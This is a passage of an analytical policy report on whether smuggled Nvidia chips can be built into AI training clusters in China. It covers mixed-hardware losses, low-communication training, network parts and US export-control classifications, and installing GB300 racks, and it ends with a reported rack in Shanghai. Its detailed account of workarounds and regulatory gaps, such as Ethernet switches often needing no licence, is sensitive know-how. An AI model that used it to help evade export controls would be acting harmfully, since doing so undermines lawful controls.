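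Mixing doesn't account for all of the 77 percent either. When four times as many chips share the same batch, each chain of servers gets fewer micro-batches and spends more of its time idle in bubbles. A uniform cluster would also lose speed if it grew fourfold and kept the same batch size. Developers can enlarge the batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each step improves the model less and less.

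Smaller tests gave similar results:

- *HARP* (2025) describes a mixed cluster with 93 percent of the peak speed of a uniform one, which trained at 82.7 percent of its actual speed. That implies a loss of about 11 percent from mixing.
- *HetCCL* (2026) reports that a pair of servers, one with Nvidia A800s and one from another vendor, took 7.6 percent longer per step than two A800 servers.
- Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, reached up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system. They work for a company, Zettabyte AI, and their tests were very small.

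A loss of 10 or 20 percent therefore seems a reasonable guess for a well-tuned mixture of Nvidia chips. The main reason for doubt is scale. The largest H2 test used 2,432 chips, all rated slower than an A100, with less total computing power than 800 H100s. Even the smallest cluster considered earlier, for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, needs seven times that computing power.

Most of these tests also used models in which every parameter is active, while many leading models are mixtures of experts. Expert parallelism is harder to balance, because the load on each chip depends on the text. Yu and colleagues left it out of their system. *HAPMoE* (2026) presents planning software for mixture-of-experts training on mixed clusters, but this kind of training is less well tested.

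A buyer may not need the most sophisticated methods. *Tangram* (2026) sorts mixed chips into uniform "islands" so that ordinary planning software can treat them as alike. Yu and colleagues tested an even simpler method on a mixture of A100s and gaming cards, keeping each copy of the model on one kind of chip. For two of five models, this was as fast as the best layout their software could find. For the other three, the best layout was 17 to 36 percent faster.

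### Clusters that rarely synchronise

Everything so far assumes that the copies of the model exchange results at every step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in which they do so much less often. The chips form several groups, each with its own copy of the model. Every group trains independently for a number of steps, often between 20 and 100. Then the groups compare how far their weights have moved and take a joint step:

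Δ = average over all groups of (θ_start − θ_group)

θ_new = θ_start − η × Δ

Here θ_start stands for the weights all groups began with, θ_group for one group's weights at the end of the round, and η for the size of the joint step. With η = 1, the new weights are the average of the groups' weights. In practice, developers also add momentum, which carries over part of the previous joint step and gives better models.

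Groups can be in different cities because they exchange so little data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of eight data centres in which the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, whereas one network card in an H100 server carries 400.

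The original method still made fast groups of chips wait for slow ones at the end of each round. The 2026 version removes most of that waiting, which makes it useful for mixed hardware. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on eight groups of chips, four groups from each of two generations of Google's accelerators. The slowest group was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added further random delays. The system spent 84 percent of its time on useful work when all groups waited for each other and 100 percent when they didn't.

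But skipping the wait altogether lowered the model's average score from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. Allowing a short grace period for late results brought the scores back up to 55.3 and 37.0 without losing any useful time.

In other experiments, the loss in quality was small. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no meaningful difference from ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted formulas to many small runs and predicted that DiLoCo would often give slightly better models than ordinary training on the same amount of text. Larger test runs confirmed the prediction, with less than a hundredth of the communication. But groups that synchronise too rarely produce worse models, which limits how far developers can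 reduce communication.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name on 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet, the biggest such run its developers knew of in March 2026. Up to 20 participants took part at a time, most with a single server of eight B200s. They trained for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed results, and began again, so their chips were computing for 94.5 percent of the time. On several standard tests, the model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023.

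Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is one forty-fifth as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimated that earlier internet-trained models had used a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest earlier run took about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, so Covenant-72B has barely narrowed the gap.

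The gap is partly due to who has tried. Volunteers with one server each cannot train a frontier model by any method. Large companies have already trained frontier models across several data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives Google's first Gemini model as an example, though Google has not disclosed how many sites it used or how far apart they were. Google could also connect its sites with far better links than the volunteers had.

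A buyer of smuggled chips could use low-communication training by building several uniform clusters, perhaps one of H100s and another of B200s, that exchange results only occasionally. Each cluster would have to hold the whole model. A model of GPT-4's size needs the 10.8 terabytes of memory cited earlier, which takes at least 58 B200s or 135 H100s, and more in practice. A single order of 512 B200s would be enough for one cluster. Each cluster would still need its own fast network. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier-sized model this way on smuggled or mismatched hardware.

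### One kind of chip per job

A company that trains models has plenty of work besides its largest pretraining run, so it can use its B200s for that run and its H100s for small experiments, serving customers, or generating answers in reinforcement learning. None of these jobs requires the two kinds of chip to keep pace with each other. The buyer in the example above would have 69 percent of the combined speed for the main run and could use the rest for other work.

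Mixing chips is worthwhile when a buyer doesn't have enough of any one kind. Suppose a buyer has 1,500 B200s and 2,200 H100s and wants to do a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. At 35 percent utilisation, the B200s alone would need 147 days. Both kinds together would need 99 to 112 days, assuming mixing reduces their combined throughput by 10 to 20 percent. Being unable to mix chips would therefore delay the run by five to seven weeks but not prevent it.

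With ten times as many chips of each kind, the buyer could do ten times as much training in the same number of days, if the losses from mixing stayed the same. That assumption is less certain, because no published experiment on mixed chips has come close to this scale. A buyer at that scale would have good reason to pay extra for a large lot of one kind, or to split the hardware into a few uniform clusters. In clusters of a few thousand chips, mixed hardware is mostly an inconvenience that competent engineers can manage.

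## Can the network that joins the chips be obtained?

Even well-matched servers can't train a large model until a scale-out network joins them. The parts for this network are easier to get than the AI chips, because Chinese companies make many of them and US rules on American parts are looser than those on the chips. Chinese laboratories have already run networks of more than 10,000 chips. Beyond a few thousand chips, the harder problem is finding engineers who can make the network fast and keep it running.

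### What comes in the box

An eight-GPU server arrives with its scale-up network complete, because NVLink and the chips that direct its traffic are on the same board as the accelerators. It usually also contains the network cards that connect it to other machines, typically one per accelerator. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each server in the cluster the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3 had eight InfiniBand cards running at 400 gigabits a second, and one Ethernet card for reaching stored data. A smuggled server probably has such cards if the intermediary ordered it as if for a real data centre. Someone who buys loose accelerator cards gets neither the NVLink board nor the network cards, so loose cards are a poor start for a training cluster.

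The buyer has to get the switches, cables and optical modules separately. A switch passes data between the machines plugged into it. An optical module, or transceiver, sits at each end of a fibre and converts electrical signals to light and back. Copper cables are cheaper and more reliable than optical links, but Patel and Nishball put their reach at under 3 metres. Optical modules that reach about 50 metres are the next cheapest. Those that reach 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances more than ten times as much. A buyer therefore saves money by putting all the servers in one hall.

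The buyer also has to choose between two network technologies. InfiniBand is designed for supercomputers, and Nvidia is its dominant supplier. Ethernet is the ordinary standard for computer networks, and many companies make equipment for it. A version of Ethernet called RoCE lets one machine read and write another's memory directly, as InfiniBand does.

Nvidia also sells Ethernet switches, called Spectrum-X, but many large customers use switches built around Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip. Patel and Nishball note that the Broadcom-based switches work with generic optical modules from any vendor, whereas Spectrum-X may require Nvidia's own expensive ones. They name two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, as typical suppliers of the generic modules. American data centres depend on Chinese networking parts enough that the White House was considering a ban on some of them in August 2026,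 according to *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (Morales, 2026).

Chinese companies also make complete networks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 6,912 optical modules in one system, or 18 per chip, and describes network production as one of China's strengths. Nvidia dropped a similar design for 256 H100s because its many optical modules made it expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

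CloudMatrix uses Huawei's interconnect, Unified Bus, which, according to Blablová and Rahman, has less than half the bandwidth of NVLink. Unified Bus is built for Ascend chips, so a buyer can't use it to replace NVLink between smuggled Nvidia chips. But the factories that supply optical modules for CloudMatrix could also supply them for a cluster of smuggled chips.

### What the US rules cover

The October 2022 export rule created new controls on advanced chips, computers containing them, and supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Networks don't have a category of their own, so whether a switch is controlled depends on older, more general entries.

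The text of these entries is in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, here as it stood in August 2026. The main entry for AI servers, 4A090, covers computers and components that contain an accelerator above the performance limits. An ordinary switch doesn't contain one. Two other entries are more relevant:

- 4A003.g covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes a second. A 400-gigabit port carries 50 gigabytes a second, 25 times the limit. The entry is subject to a national-security control, which means that exports to China need a licence.
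- 4A994.j covers external links between computers faster than 80 megabytes a second, if 4A003 doesn't already cover them. It is subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which don't by themselves require a licence for China.

Neither entry covers passive equipment, such as plain copper cables, or "network access controllers", a term that on an ordinary reading includes network cards. Cards and switches that encrypt data may fall under other entries.

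The speed of a modern AI switch is well above both limits, so its status depends on the words "specially designed". An Ethernet switch can serve an office, a bank or a video service as well as an AI cluster, so its maker can reasonably classify it as general telecommunications equipment, which has its own part of the list. This is harder to argue for an InfiniBand switch, because its main use is joining computers into a cluster. The list doesn't name products, so its text alone doesn't settle how either switch is classified. Manufacturers classify their own products and can ask the bureau for a ruling.

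A separate rule restricts equipment by its end use. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for items in several categories, including 4A003 and 4A994, if the seller knows that they are for a supercomputer in China. The rule covers installation, maintenance and repair as well as construction. BIS normally refuses licence applications, but it decides case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job, which is plausible for Ethernet switches.

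US regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within about 1,200 cubic metres. A hall with 2,000 H100s would qualify. An American supplier therefore can't knowingly sell 4A994 switches for such a cluster without a licence, even though it could sell the same switches to other Chinese customers. But the rule is hard to enforce against a distributor who sells a few dozen switches at a time and doesn't know where they will end up.

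BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), doesn't seem to change this. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's new data-centre control covers advanced chips, computers containing them and related items that meet the same performance limits.

| Part | Main suppliers | Chinese alternative | US licence for China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
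| NVLink in the server | Nvidia | None that fits Nvidia chips | Required, as part of the server |
| Network cards | Nvidia, Broadcom | Limited | Depends on classification; outside 4A003.g and 4A994.j |
| InfiniBand switches | Nvidia | Ethernet instead | Required if 4A003.g applies, or for a known supercomputer |
| Ethernet switches | Nvidia, makers using Broadcom chips | Huawei, H3C, Ruijie | Often not required, except for a known supercomputer |
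| Optical modules | Innolight, Eoptolink, Nvidia | Plentiful | Little practical effect, since China makes them |

Some evidence suggests that InfiniBand switches reach China. DeepSeek built its cluster with 400-gigabit InfiniBand switches and H800s, which Nvidia introduced only after the October 2022 controls. Nvidia's current InfiniBand switch for Hopper clusters has 64 ports of that speed in a box one rack unit high, according to the *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual*. Nvidia's specifications also list a power input "for China only". This suggests that the company designed the switch with Chinese customers in mind, but doesn't show that it can sell the switch there today without a licence.

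### How many switches a cluster needs

A network is non-blocking if all its chips can send data at full speed at once. The usual way to build one is to arrange switches in levels. In a two-level network of 64-port switches, each lower switch connects to 32 chips and uses its other 32 ports to connect to the upper level. Each upper switch uses one port for each lower switch, so there can be at most 64 lower switches, which connect 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips. The lower switches' 2,048 upward links fill the ports of 32 upper switches, for a total of 96 switches.

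For switches with k ports, the general formulas are:

two levels: k²/2 chips, 3k/2 switches

three levels: k³/4 chips, 5k²/4 switches

A full three-level network of 64-port switches joins 65,536 chips and needs 5,120 switches. That is 32 times as many chips as the two-level network joins, but 53 times as many switches. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the two-level network costs $9 million and the three-level network $491 million, or about $4,400 and $7,500 per chip. If an eight-GPU server costs about $270,000, the network adds 13 to 22 percent to the price. The percentage is lower for smuggled servers because they cost more.

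DeepSeek's engineers avoided the third level by building several separate networks, which they call planes. The first accelerator in every server connects to the first plane, the second accelerator to the second plane, and so on up to eight. Data for an accelerator on another plane first moves to that plane's accelerator inside a server, usually by NVLink. Each plane is a two-level network with room for 2,048 accelerators, so eight planes can join 16,384 accelerators with 768 switches. The cost per chip is the same as in the smallest network, and congestion on one plane doesn't slow the others.

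Ethernet switches have an advantage here because the leading models have 128 ports at 400 gigabits.

| Design | With 64-port switches | With 128-port switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | 2,048 chips, 96 switches | 8,192 chips, 192 switches |
| Two levels, eight planes | 16,384 chips, 768 switches | 65,536 chips, 1,536 switches |
| Three levels | 65,536 chips, 5,120 switches | 524,288 chips, 20,480 switches |

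A buyer who can't get InfiniBand needs fewer switches with Ethernet. Connecting 65,536 chips takes 5,120 InfiniBand switches in three levels, but only 1,536 Ethernet switches in eight planes.

### What a slower network costs

A network that connects every chip to every other at full speed is expensive, so most operators of very large clusters build islands with a non-blocking network inside each and fewer links between them. Engineers call the part with fewer links oversubscribed. Patel and Nishball describe an older Meta design for up to 32,000 chips, in which a top level with 7:1 oversubscription joined eight islands. When all the chips send data between islands at once, each gets a seventh of the speed it has within its island.

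The effect on a training run depends on which traffic has to cross the slow links. For data parallelism, the standard method has each chip send roughly twice the size of its own share of the weight changes at every step:

time ≈ 2 × bytes of weight changes per chip ÷ link speed

If 512 chips hold a trillion-parameter model and the proposed change to each parameter takes two bytes, each chip's share is about 4 gigabytes, so it sends about 8 gigabytes. That takes 0.16 seconds over a 400-gigabit link and 1.1 seconds over a link seven times slower. DeepSeek's training steps lasted about 20 seconds, so the exchange over the slower link would take up between 5 and 6 percent of a similar step, or less if the chips kept computing during the exchange. Operators can reduce the traffic further by adding up the changes within each island first.

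Expert parallelism is much more sensitive to network speed, because chips have to exchange data in every layer that contains experts. Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for DeepSeek-V3. For each token in each of these layers, a chip sends about 7,000 numbers to each of up to four servers at one byte per number, and the results come back at two bytes per number, for a total of up to 84,000 bytes. If each chip handles 4,096 tokens at a time, as in one of their tests, the transfers for one layer take about 9 milliseconds at the 40 gigabytes a second that the network cards achieved in practice. Computing the layer takes about 13 milliseconds at the speed of the actual training run, so the transfers can take place during the computation.

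With links half as fast, the transfers would take 17 milliseconds, and the chips would lose about a quarter of their speed waiting for them. With links one-seventh as fast, the transfers would take 60 milliseconds, and the chips would be idle almost 80 percent of the time.

A buyer with a weak network between islands can therefore still train a large model well if each island holds at least one complete copy of it. An island of 2,048 chips is more than big enough for most current models. Patel and Nishball report that one major company joins its InfiniBand islands through the ordinary Ethernet network that its data centres already use for other traffic. If that network is too slow, the islands can synchronise less often, using the methods described in the previous section.

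Ethernet has weaknesses inside an island too. Zhao and colleagues measured a delay of 3.6 microseconds for a small message between machines on the same RoCE switch, compared with 2.8 for InfiniBand. Between machines on different switches, the delay was 5.6 microseconds for RoCE and 3.7 for InfiniBand.

Congestion is a bigger problem. By default, an Ethernet network assigns each stream of data to one path. Ordinary traffic consists of many small streams, which spread out fairly evenly, but AI training produces a few huge, regular ones, so several can land on the same link while other links are empty. In DeepSeek's tests, such congestion sharply reduced the bandwidth of the exchanges that training relies on. Adaptive routing, which spreads packets over many paths, performed much better, but it requires switches that support it and engineers to tune it.

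The communication software also needs adapting. In 2024, Nvidia's standard library, NCCL, was optimised only for Nvidia's own networks. Patel and Nishball judged that Tomahawk 5 switches could perform about as well, but only if the customer had good network engineers to adapt NCCL. They assumed that anyone with $4 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips could afford them, but it is less clear that a company spending $100 million on smuggled servers could.

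### What Chinese teams have built

The cluster DeepSeek has described publicly is small, with 2,048 H800s, but designing it took considerable skill. Because NVLink is slow on the H800, DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training and relied more on the scale-out network, which runs at about a quarter of the H800's NVLink speed in each direction. They also changed the model to suit the network. The model's 256 main experts can be spread over eight servers, but the software restricts each token to experts on at most four of them. A token crosses the scale-out network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it on to the right chips inside. Moving this data took up to 20 of the processing blocks on each H800 away from training the model.

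Zhao and colleagues also compared the multi-plane network with a conventional one on the same cluster. DeepSeek-V3 trained at 272.8 billion tokens a day on the multi-plane network and 272.5 billion on the conventional one, a difference within measurement error. Utilisation was about 44 percent on both, measured against the chips' 16-bit speed. The test covered only 2,048 chips, an eighth of what the design can hold. DeepSeek stopped at "just over two thousand" chips because of "policy and regulatory constraints", which most likely refers to limits on chip sales rather than a shortage of switches.

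Larger companies had already gone further. In 2024, ByteDance described a system called MegaScale, which trained a model of 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs and reached 55 percent utilisation. It used a three-level Ethernet network of 64-port switches with Broadcom chips. That same year, Alibaba described HPN, an Ethernet network it had already used in production for more than eight months. HPN joins about 15,000 GPUs with only two levels of switches and two planes. Each server connects to two switches at the lowest level, so the failure of one switch doesn't cut the server off.

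Both companies employ many network engineers and had legal access to the equipment. Their results show that the skill to build these networks exists in China and that a large Chinese cluster doesn't need InfiniBand. If Meituan trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, as it claims, at least one Chinese team has since connected about four times as many chips as ByteDance did, though not Nvidia chips.

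### Where the network becomes the limit

The next table applies these designs to B200 clusters for training runs of 3 × 10^25, 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, with one 400-gigabit port per chip. The last column uses Patel and Nishball's assumption that the link between a chip's network card and its first switch fails once every five years on average.

| Cluster | 64-port switches | 128-port switches | Average time between link failures |
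| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,450 B200s | 115 | 57 | 18 hours |
| 24,500 B200s | 1,900 | 570 | 1.8 hours |
| 82,000 B200s | 6,400 | 3,200 | 32 minutes |

Equipment is hardly an obstacle for the smallest cluster. Even 115 InfiniBand switches would fit in three racks, and anyone who can smuggle more than 300 servers can probably smuggle those too. A buyer who prefers not to smuggle switches can use Chinese Ethernet ones. A small team can cope with a failed link every 18 hours by keeping spare modules and a few spare servers. DeepSeek built a network of almost this size and published much of what it learned.

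A cluster of 24,500 B200s needs hundreds or thousands of switches. That is too many to collect unnoticed from an American supplier, but Chinese manufacturers could make them. The cluster's optical modules wouldn't strain Chinese production either. A two-level network uses up to four modules per chip, one at each end of two links, so this cluster would need up to about 98,000, roughly the number in 14 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems.

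Skill is the more serious limit at this size. A link fails every couple of hours, and in the usual design one dead link takes a whole eight-GPU server out of the run. Without software that quickly replaces the lost server, the cluster would spend much of its time restarting. ByteDance and Alibaba have shown they can handle roughly half as many chips. A smaller company, or a reseller with servers from many sources, would have to hire people from firms like these. Until it did, its chips might run at 20 percent utilisation instead of 35, and the same run would then need 43,000 B200s, according to the earlier estimates.

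No Chinese team has published results from a cluster comparable to 82,000 B200s, using any chips, so the difficulty of networking one is harder to judge. Patel and Nishball note that one of the clusters of 100,000 H100s under construction in 2024 used Ethernet. Chinese engineers could probably build a similar network with time and practice. They would get that practice on legally bought or domestic chips, because a cluster of 82,000 B200s would need about 39 percent of all the computing power smuggled into China in 2025.

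## Can a Blackwell rack be smuggled and put to work?

The examples so far have used eight-GPU servers, but Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell systems are whole racks that weigh about as much as a car. Loan documents indicate that at least one such rack reached a data centre in Shanghai. Installing a rack is much harder than installing a server, though a modern liquid-cooled data centre already has most of what is needed. A buyer who can get only eight-GPU servers can still train large models. Lacking racks is a bigger disadvantage when running those models quickly and cheaply for many users.

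### Servers and racks

Nvidia sells B200 and B300 chips in eight-GPU servers, as it did with Hopper, and GB200 and GB300 chips mainly in NVL72 racks. Supermicro (2025) announced in September that it was shipping both B300 servers and GB300 racks in volume, so an intermediary posing as a legitimate customer could have ordered either.

| | Eight-GPU server | NVL72 rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 |
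| Weight | about 140 kg | over 1,500 kg |
| Power | about 14 kW | 120–140 kW |
| Cooling | air or liquid | liquid |
| Accelerator memory | 2.3 TB (B300) | 20.7 TB (GB300) |

The server's weight and power figures are for Nvidia's own DGX B200. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB300 'Blackwell Ultra' AI GPU*, each GB300 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, so a rack's 72 chips draw about 100 kilowatts, not counting its other parts.

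Eight-GPU servers are similar to the NVL72 in weight and power draw per chip. Nine of them also contain 72 chips, weigh almost 1.3 tonnes and draw nearly 130 kilowatts. But a buyer can acquire the servers one at a time, put each in a different cabinet and cool them with air. Gigabyte's *Giga Computing Showcases Rack Scale Solutions at NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) describes both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions of the B300 server. The NVL72 needs all its power and cooling within less than one square metre of floor space.

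The rack holds 18 thin servers called compute trays. Each has four Blackwell chips and two of Nvidia's Grace processors, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GB200*. Nine more trays contain 18 NVLink switch chips. Each of the 72 Blackwell chips has one link to each switch chip, for a total of 1,296 links. Each link uses four thin copper cables, each a pair of wires, so 5,184 cables run down the back of the rack in a bundle called the spine. The spine lets any Blackwell chip send data to any other at 900 gigabytes a second, 18 times the speed of a 400-gigabit network card.

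### What 72 linked chips add

Very large mixture-of-experts models benefit most from an NVL72 rack, because expert parallelism creates heavy traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's main experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so much of this traffic had to cross the scale-out network. All 64 would fit in one NVL72, where the traffic would stay on NVLink.

By the previous section's estimate, the transfers for one layer on DeepSeek's H800s take 9 milliseconds, which fits within the 13 milliseconds of computation. A B200 computes about 2.3 times as fast and would finish the computation in under 6 milliseconds. With the same 400-gigabit network cards, the transfers would still take 9 milliseconds, so the chips would be idle about a third of the time. Inside an NVL72, the transfers would take about a millisecond.

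A buyer of eight-GPU servers can recover much of this loss. B300 servers normally come with 800-gigabit cards, which would cut the transfers to a little over 4 milliseconds, short enough to fit within the computation time again. Engineers can also design the model to send each token to fewer servers, as DeepSeek did. No equivalent of the NVL72 was widely used with Hopper chips, yet xAI trained Grok 3, a leading model of early 2025, on eight-GPU Hopper servers. A buyer without racks therefore needs better engineers, or more chips, to do the same training.

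The advantage is larger in inference. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers in order, so delays add up. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each token to nine experts, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

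time per exchange = 3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ link speed

This exchange takes 121 microseconds over a 400-gigabit link, which carries 50 gigabytes a second. Each chip alternates between two such batches, and the model has 61 layers, so each token takes at least 2 × 61 × 121 microseconds, or 14.8 milliseconds. That limits each user to about 67 tokens a second. With an NVL72's links, the exchange takes 6.7 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower because the chips also need time to compute and read from memory.

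The rack's shared memory is another advantage. For a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, nine separate B300 servers need nine copies, which leaves 11.7 terabytes for the data stored for each conversation (the KV cache). One GB300 rack needs a single copy and has 19.7 terabytes left, so it can handle longer conversations or more users at once. Before the GB300 went on sale, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that the NVL72 would make running models more than ten times as economical, especially when they reason at length before answering. The prediction didn't compare the rack specifically with B300 servers.

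One NVL72 is thus useful on its own for inference, even if its owner has no others to connect it to.

### What it takes to install one

A data centre built for ordinary servers needs modification before it can house an NVL72. The rack puts more than two tonnes on each square metre of floor, too much for many raised floors, and needs roughly ten times the power of a typical cabinet in an older hall. Shelves in the rack convert the building's supply to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a thick copper bar that the trays plug into. When the rack draws 130 kilowatts, the bar carries about 2,600 amperes.

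Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and liquid has to carry most of it away. The required flow depends on how much the liquid warms up as it passes through:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

Removing 130 kilowatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would require a flow of about 3 litres a second. A unit with pumps and a heat exchanger keeps the coolant in the rack apart from the building's water. The coolant has to be clean because it passes through very narrow channels in the metal plates on top of the chips. Chinese data-centre builders can do all of this. Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that was the world's fastest in 2016, used water cooling.

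The software is more specific to Nvidia. One operating system controls all the accelerators in an eight-GPU server, whereas each of the 18 compute trays in an NVL72 runs its own. Nvidia's fabric software, which runs on the switch trays, has to find every link, work out the routes and add each chip to the shared network. Another program lets software on one tray use the memory of chips on another. The compute and switch trays also need compatible firmware. If any of this fails, the rack can function as 72 loosely connected chips. Getting repairs and updates without Nvidia's help is also difficult.

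Technicians then check for leaks, measure the error rate on the links, make all 72 chips exchange data at once, and run the rack at full load to expose weak parts. Legitimate customers can pay someone to do much of this. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, sells consulting, deployment and after-sales support with its systems, and Supermicro advertises pre-validated racks that can start work on the first day. A smuggler's customer can't openly ask either company to send engineers to Shanghai, but still benefits from the factory's tests if the rack arrives intact.

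Taking the rack apart makes it easier to move, since two people can lift a tray, but it invalidates some of that testing. Dust or a bent contact in the spine's connectors can make a link unreliable without breaking it, and the fault may show up only as slow training. Hose couplings can leak after rough handling. Leftover coolant can freeze in transit, and air bubbles can get into the loop when technicians refill it. The rebuilt rack therefore needs all the tests again, run by people who know what the results should look like.

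Trays are a poor purchase without the rest of the rack, because all of a chip's NVLink connections run through the spine. Without it, even the four chips in a single tray can't reach each other over NVLink. An eight-GPU server is much more useful for training than two loose trays.

Even large American companies had trouble with the first racks. The Information reported in January 2025 that GB200 racks were overheating and had faulty connections between chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. By May, according to the Financial Times, suppliers had dealt with leaks, software bugs and connection problems well enough to speed up production. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, an August 2025 article, still found that nobody had completed a large training run on the racks. Wccftech (2025) reported that Nvidia also dropped a new circuit board planned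 for the GB300 because of a signal problem and went back to the GB200's sturdier design.

Anyone who smuggled a GB200 rack in early 2025 would have faced these faults without the manufacturer's help. By the end of the year, more of the faults had known fixes. American laboratories now train their most advanced models on these chips. The GB300 fits the same basic rack as the GB200, so engineers who have learned to run one can apply most of what they know to the other.

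### The argument that racks are too big to smuggle

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that systems this large were unlikely to be diverted. He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighed "nearly two tons", that nobody would put one in a pocket or backpack, and that such systems were "fairly easy to keep track of" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’*, 2025). He added that Nvidia's customers knew the rules and monitored themselves carefully. That same month, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the AI company Anthropic's stories of chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters as "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, 2025).

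Large-scale smugglers send servers as freight. In the cases described earlier, intermediaries bought the servers openly and gave a false end user before shipping them on. Huang is right that nobody can carry a rack through an airport in a suitcase, but a forklift and a lorry can move its 1,500 kilograms. Tom's Hardware pointed out that criminals regularly ship stolen cars of about that weight across borders.

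Size does raise the cost and risk of each shipment. A rack takes up more room than a server, needs careful handling, and is worth several million dollars, all of which would be lost if customs officers seized it. It also needs a suitable building, which most small buyers don't have. Most smugglers therefore have reason to prefer eight-GPU servers, but these problems matter less to a wealthy buyer with a data centre ready.

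The claim that racks are easy to track is harder to defend. Nvidia planned to ship about 30,000 of them in 2025, according to Wccftech. The smallest training cluster considered earlier, with about 2,450 Blackwell chips, would need 34 racks, or roughly one in every 900 of that year's planned shipments. Nvidia also reaches many customers through server makers such as Gigabyte, which sell to data-centre companies. After a few resales, the original seller may not know where a rack is.

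### A GB300 rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project (carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Its journalists learned of the chips from documents that the firms or their lenders had submitted to Chinese authorities to record loans.

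One firm, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The November filing listed the rack's serial number. Bloomberg's journalists entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

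The other firm, Shanghai Kezhan, belongs to a Tokyo company. In late 2025 it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency, and the documents described a GB200 server at the same site. Kezhan also listed 32 H200 servers, which would hold 256 chips at the usual eight per server. The first licensed H200s didn't reach China until August 2026, so if the documents are accurate, these chips were almost certainly smuggled too.

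The site has business ties to Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose imports Nvidia audited in 2025. Century Huatong, a Chinese gaming company, developed the data centre and has a stake in another company whose former overseas subsidiary became Megaspeed, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). Relatives of Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, once held shares in a related company through an investment firm. In 2020, Tencent announced a partnership to develop the site, but it says it has never owned or operated it.

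These ties don't show that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Shuoyao said its relationship with Megaspeed was limited to ordinary commercial cooperation, Stan reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It said earlier that inspections by the US and Malaysian governments and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In late October 2026, before the Shanghai report appeared, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). His statement could be true even if the rack is in Shanghai, because the rack may have come through a different company.

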